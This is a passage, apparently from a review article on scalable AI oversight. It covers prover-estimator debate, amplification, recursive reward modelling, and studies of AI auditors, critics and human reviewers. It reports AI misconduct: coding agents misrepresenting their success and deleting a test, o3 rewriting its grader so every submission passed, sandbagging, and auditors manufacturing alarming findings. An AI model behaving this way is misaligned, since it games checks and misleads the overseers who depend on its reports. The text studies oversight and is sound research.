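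The protocol's designer chooses a value of ρ in advance, and each round's rewards are ρ times as large as those in the round before. An estimator that gets away with a false probability early on then loses more when the prover exposes it. With ρ set to 4 and only one round of splitting, the opening reward has a weight of 1/16, the consistency check 1/4 and the human verdict 1. The prover's best average rewards for defending each conclusion are:

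| Prover's argument | If the estimator says the conclusion is true | If the estimator says it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight of 12 studies support the drug | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 100 subclaims, all necessary and all true | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| 100 subclaims, one false, and nobody knows which | 0.0725 | 0 |

The estimator wants the smaller number in each row. It does best to tell the truth about the studies, because to deny the conclusion it would have to underrate each favourable study by 25 points, which the prover can easily expose. It also does best to tell the truth about the bridge argument when that argument is false, but when it is true, the estimator does better by lying. The lie leaves the prover with 0.01, almost as little as the prover gets for a false argument.

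Setting ρ to 100 would make honesty the estimator's best policy for the true bridge argument too. In general, an honest prover with a ρ-stable argument is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ at 100 and one round, that minimum is 1/10,000, so the guarantee covers fragile arguments but separates them from false ones by only a tiny reward.

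### What the 2026 correction changed

The first version of the protocol's main theorem, published in 2025, was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the six researchers on the July 2026 version, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The old definition limited changes in the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others (a conditional probability), while the new one limits changes in the chance that each subclaim is wrong considered alone (a marginal probability).

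Suppose the estimator gives each of the eight favourable drug studies a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least two studies are wrong, which is enough for the majority to fail. But the estimator can instead assign a 40% chance that exactly two studies, chosen at random, are wrong and a 60% chance that none are. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority now fails 40% of the time.

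In that second case, if exactly one of the first seven studies is wrong, the eighth is certain to be wrong. A 10% limit on conditional probabilities would exclude this estimate, so an argument could count as stable even if the estimate would overturn it. Yet the protocol passes only the marginal probability of the chosen subclaim to the next round, where the prover can expose an error of just ten percentage points. The corrected condition must also hold when doubts are linked in this way, so fewer arguments meet it.

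### Why false arguments lose even without stability

The protocol's guarantee against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. The estimator needs only to give probabilities that the prover can't, on average, distinguish from the truth, and it can do this without determining which subclaims are true. If the prover can't find a probability that is wrong in a predictable direction, it can't get much reward, however fragile its argument is.

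The proof builds such an estimator in stages. It starts with one that assigns equal probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. If the prover has a test that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth, the proof shifts them in the direction the test indicates. With q subclaims and a tolerance of δ, no useful test is left after at most about 2^q/δ² corrections. The resulting estimator reuses the prover's own abilities many times, so a prover would gain little from secretly knowing which subclaim was false.

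This procedure proves that a good estimator exists, but nobody can run it, because each correction requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy.

They describe the estimator's computing needs as comparable to the prover's, but the constants may be very large. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims and has 91 digits for 100. The prover therefore has to split a claim into a few parts at a time and use more rounds. The bound also grows with the inverse square of the reward difference to be detected. With ρ at 4 and five rounds of splitting, an honest prover's guaranteed reward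 is 1/4,096, which multiplies the bound by at least 17 million. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong in any single debate. But the developers can check the prover's average reward after training, and if it falls below a known threshold, they know the method has failed.

### True arguments that the protocol rejects

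Accepting long arguments that are true is harder than avoiding obfuscated ones, since an overseer could avoid those by rejecting every long argument. Prover-estimator debate lets the overseer accept true arguments only if they are stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the loss of unstable true arguments for the sake of safety, because their protocol can't distinguish them from unstable false ones.

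Mathematical proofs are an important example because a single false step can ruin them. Ten halvings reduce a proof of 1,024 steps to one step, and both halves have to be right each time, so ρ is 2 and the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2^11, or 1/2,048. Separating true proofs from false ones would therefore take roughly a thousand debates or more, which gives the protocol no real advantage over checking steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require a computer-checked proof in Lean for the mathematical parts and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

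A prover needs only one stable way to split each question, and training encourages it to look for one because unstable splits lose. For the bridge, it might replace the chain of 100 calculations with several independent tests of the whole structure. But nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano expected that many important decisions would have no argument that was small or robust enough. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write down an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

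With this protocol, the estimator no longer has to find the false subclaim, but an honest prover has to find the estimator's wrong probability. The theorem also assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it might have to defend, which Irving lists as a requirement alongside stability and compactness. A model that is right about a bridge because it has learned from thousands of other bridges may not meet this requirement.

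*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four things needed to train a model towards the right goals. The other three are debate itself, good human input and a guarantee that the model explores enough strategies during training. The 2026 protocol is at best a partial solution to obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to handle systematic mistakes by the human judge, and how to handle debaters that hide information in their choice of subclaims.

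The value of a partial solution depends on how hard the whole problem is. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, debated this in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream alignment research. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view has less reason to expect that the remaining gaps in the debate protocol will be closed in time.

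### Amplification

Amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, also splits questions into parts, but it has no opponent looking for mistakes. Beth Barnes described the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. To answer a larger question, the person then splits it into parts and passes them to that model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. Repeating this produces a single model that should answer as a large tree of people would, with each person handling one small part.

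Mistakes can multiply in such a tree. Suppose each question splits into three, every participant makes a mistake 1% of the time, and one wrong subanswer is enough to make the answer above it wrong. If the mistakes are independent and training copies each team perfectly, the results are:

| Rounds of amplification | Participants in the equivalent tree | Right final answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
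| 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% |

Stability determines how fast the errors grow here too. Each round multiplies the error rate by up to ρ, which is 3 in the table, and then adds the rate of mistakes made in combining the subanswers. If the person always split questions so that ρ was 1, at least 95% of final answers would be right after four rounds.

The number of checks needed to trace a wrong answer to its source depends on what the investigator can judge. An investigator who can tell whether each subanswer is right can start at the top, find a wrong one among the three, and follow it down, which takes at most 12 checks over four levels. But people use amplification because the larger questions are too hard for them to judge. They may only be able to check whether each answer follows from the three below it. That check doesn't show which branch to follow,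 so in the worst case they have to repeat it for all 121 participants.

The investigator also has to recover the tree of subquestions, because the final model gives its answer directly. The investigator can produce a tree by asking earlier models the subquestions again, but the final model may not have reached its answer that way.

Obfuscated arguments have a counterpart in amplification. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes it as a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model can't answer. The final answer may then be wrong, and it isn't always possible to distinguish this tree of subquestions from a good one without unpacking all of it. This can happen without any debater trying to deceive anyone.

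### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train a model by rewarding its outputs, and use other models to help evaluate them. People trained these helper models on easier tasks by evaluating their outputs, perhaps with help from still earlier models.

Suppose a model writes a report on the 12 drug studies. One helper checks the statistics in each study, another checks whether the report describes the studies correctly, and a person uses their findings to decide the reward. If the statistics helper makes an occasional random mistake, the conclusion will probably still hold, because overturning it requires two of the eight favourable studies to be wrong. But if the helper never detects a certain kind of flawed comparison, all eight could have that flaw. Stability doesn't help in that case, because it limits the damage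 only when each part is unlikely to be wrong.

The person can't learn anything about this mistake from the reward. To trace it to the statistics helper's work, an investigator needs a record of what each helper reported and an independent way to check those reports. Finding out why the helper overlooks the flaw is a problem of causal attribution. The cause may be the evaluations used to train it, or an earlier helper that made the same mistake. Correcting the helper wouldn't correct the report-writing model, which has already been rewarded for reports that rely on the flawed comparison. The developers would have to find those rewards and train the model again.

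## What people and weaker judges do with a flag

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all ultimately depend on the judgement of a person or a weaker model. Many overseers have a simpler job, reviewing outputs that an automatic detector has flagged.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed, and that the detector catches 98% of flawed outputs but also flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 98 of the 100 flawed outputs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about one in six of its 593 flags is right.

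The time it takes to sort these flags depends on whether they point to a specific passage. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a whole output and two minutes to check one passage, and that a flag on a flawed output points to the right passage 75% of the time. That percentage is how often GPT-5.5 gave the same reason as the experts when it correctly rejected a proof.

| What the reviewer does with each flag | Hours of work | Flawed outputs found |
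| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the whole output | 198 | 98 |
| Checks only the named place | 20 | 74 |
| Checks the named place, then reads the rest if that place is fine | 193 | 98 |

A flag that names the location of a suspected error saves a lot of time only if the reviewer is willing to dismiss the flag after checking that location. Most flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who keeps reading whenever the named location is fine ends up reading nearly everything. But dismissing those flags without reading further means missing the flawed outputs whose flags point to the wrong place.

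An error rate of 1% is close to that of AI agents in practice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At a 2% error rate, 29% of the detector's flags would be right.

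### AI auditors

Hall and Thompson measured these rates in October 2026 for five AI auditors, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra. They used transcripts of agents working on METR's test tasks, which human reviewers had already labelled. The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 detected 98% of the reward hacking, the same rate as in the example above. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A detector with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour.

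Some of the cases were easy. In one, which all the auditors caught, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its program so that every submission would pass, and explained the plan in its written reasoning. The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret because most of the examples were artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning. A model that sandbags without instructions might leave different traces.

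Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not good enough where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to sort the flags. If q is the share of outputs flagged, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flawed outputs is

(q − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 1%. But when errors are rare, a small change in f changes the answer a lot. If the false alarm rate were actually 4.5%, the same number of flags would mean that 1.5% of the outputs were flawed. Reading a random sample of the flagged outputs is safer. If 17 flags in a sample of 100 are right, the 593 flags probably include between 65 and 150 real errors, and reading the sample takes 33 hours instead of the 198 needed to read all 593.

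People can also use flags as a ranking to choose which transcripts to read. When Anthropic tested its pre-deployment audit on three saboteur models, the automated auditor exposed only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

The amount of human review a system needs also depends on how well its errors can be told apart from its successes, as well as how many errors it makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

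Training an auditor to find more problems can lead to more false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model it was investigating. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one separately, and used harmless models with nothing to find for half of the training. With these changes, the trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 overall and rarely raised a false alarm.

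### Where people's checks fail

A person who suspects an error still has to find it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who supervised a coding agent on tasks with a hidden defect, such as refund rules that didn't match the requirements. The 71 attempts went as follows:

| Stage | Attempts that got this far |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's code contained a hidden defect | 71 |
| The person examined risks related to the requirements | 40 |
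| The person produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person got the defect fixed | 26 |

In the first round, 92% of people did some extra checking rather than simply trust the agent. But 31 of the 45 failures happened because the person never examined the relevant risks, and a flag naming the refund rules might have prevented many of these. It would have done less for the five people who had the evidence but didn't understand what it meant. Parnin and Orso's students had the same trouble when they clicked on a faulty line and kept searching.

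Reviewers may also stop checking when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review briefs for a client and let it look up the figures. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenter told it instead that the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

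Across the experiment, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it had looked up no such line in any of the 16 reviews where an error got through. The study used a single model and stated the cost of each lookup in the prompt, so the effect may be larger or smaller in people. But a person sorting 593 flags, five out of six of them wrong, has a similar reason to stop checking.

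*Counting the Bandages* also gives a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing a kind of task. If an error rate of q would be acceptable, reviewers should first complete about 3/q audits without finding an error. For a rate of 1%, that means 300 clean audits. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

### Early experiments with written critiques

A critique can direct a person to the error and explain it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in short summaries, with or without critiques from a model. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead.

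For every 100 flaws that unassisted people reported, assisted people reported about 150, of which roughly 100 came straight from the model's critiques and perhaps 50 were their own. Assisted people may have found fewer flaws themselves because the model had already listed the obvious ones, or because they searched less once they had a list.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with human ratings to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell a critique that found one from a critique that only sounded good.

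CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also described some bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them.

CriticGPT attached each comment to a quoted passage, so reviewers knew where to look. When reviewers started from its comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented ones. Reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false claims, which was easier than finding bugs from scratch.

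### When help makes people repeat the model's mistakes

Recent results are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. For each question, they took the most common answer from three people.

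In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers were in random order and carried no confidence scores. Rescaled to 1,000 questions, the results were:

| | Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 127 | 498 | 625 |
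| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 71 | 546 | 617 |

The total barely changed, but people caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors, 20.6% instead of 36.7%. In another condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors they caught fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

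An overseer who already has the model's answer benefits from asking people only because of the 127 corrections. Sonnet alone got 65.3% of the questions right. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unassisted people would get 78.0% right, but only about 72% if the people were assisted. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and couldn't reliably tell whom to believe. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources for every question.

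People also had trouble choosing the right answer when it was among the suggestions they saw. On a dataset about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The people didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so either the rationale for that answer was more persuasive or people tend to make the same mistake themselves.

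Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational and don't claim that they show the causal effect of the assistance. "Wrong" also refers to the answer Sonnet gave in a separate test, which could differ from the suggestions people saw. On two factual datasets, the separately tested models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. On one of these, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and outdated or missing information may be part of the reason. But the pattern also appeared on unsafe agent plans. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

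### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), people checked factual claims in sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted passages from what it found, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

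They concentrated on 280 sentences where the assistant was unsure. Its verdict was right for only 60.5% of them, while people working alone averaged 69.3%. Search results and quoted evidence, without the reasoning or verdict, raised people's accuracy to 73.3%:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
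| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could be chance, but the evidence did no visible harm. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

Verdicts misled people more clearly when they came with reasoning or a confidence score than when they came alone, so an explanation can make a wrong verdict more harmful. Another group saw two complete arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. This format avoided the harm but didn't help either, perhaps because people ignored both arguments.

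When people with the quoted evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, 91.3% of the final verdicts were right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. But by a later round, the same pool of people had become much better at checking facts unaided. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate.

### Weak AI judges

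Language models acting as judges can make the same mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. A proposer wrote an answer, a critic (a copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge ruled on the answer. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

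The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a grid changes according to an unstated rule. The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had done its own checking.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
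| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 122B, judged by 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B, judged by 20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, judged by Qwen 3 4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own after the critic had argued.

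Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree with a given total size, and the critic said that it accepted totals that were too small. The judge made up a three-node test that neither debater had tried. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, but the program accepted a smaller one, so the judge rejected the program. In the other problem, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, which it did not, and approved it with 99% confidence.

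One critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged. On code, adding a second consultant that defended its own answer didn't reliably help, so the gain didn't come simply from giving the judge more text. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B one reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic and about the same with one.

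The weakest judge, Qwen 3 4B, was often right by luck. It hadn't done the work needed to justify 30% to 75% of its correct rejections, depending on the format. Claude Opus assessed both this and whether judges had done their own checking, and no human reviewed a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss is too large to explain by ordinary variation between samples.

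In the successful pairings, the judges' scores with a critic present were also within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly and got about the same result. In the first Qwen pairing, the critic endorsed a wrong answer in 7.2% of cases and the judge did so in 8.7%. The critic rejected a right answer in 3.5% of cases and the judge did so in 3.4%. A separate judge is most valuable when the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train critics to deceive. On the programming tasks, the prompt even stated that the critic would lose if it rejected an answer that the judge found correct.

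There were only five pairings, and in each one either the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims, or neither was true. So it is also unclear whether a better critic would be enough without that checking, or whether checking would help if the critic were no better than the judge.

### When a reason helps and when it only persuades

The 593 flags from the first example show how much depends on checking. Suppose each flag now comes with a reason, and that reviewers accept the reason for 74 of the 98 flawed outputs. With made-up figures for the false alarms:

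| What the reviewer does with the reason | False alarms accepted, out of 495 | Accepted flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks it against the output | 10 | 88% |
| Reads it and finds it convincing | 248 | 23% |

Without reasons, 17% of the flags are right, so persuasion adds very little. A reason is informative only to the extent that reviewers accept it more often for flawed outputs than for sound ones. Even a detailed reason carries no information if the critic can write an equally convincing one about a sound output.

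There is some evidence that this happens more often with programming problems than with puzzles. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' work rejected a right answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming problems. An invented rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, which a judge can check. But an invented account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that isn't running the program. A judge that could run it could check the account, which would make this kind of reason useful rather than just persuasive.

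A judge can also make mistakes when it checks a program itself. The original prompt told the Qwen judge to work through a test case itself and to name a failing input before rejecting a program. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program on which both debaters agreed, claiming that one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line above it prevented this. A simpler prompt without these instructions improved the Qwen judge's verdicts when there was no critic, but made the gpt-oss judge's verdicts worse.

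Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and judge on a small labelled sample before relying on them, to see whether the critic is more accurate and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Shi and colleagues' results suggest also measuring the judge's accuracy separately on cases where the assistant is wrong, because it can fall sharply on those cases while overall accuracy barely changes.
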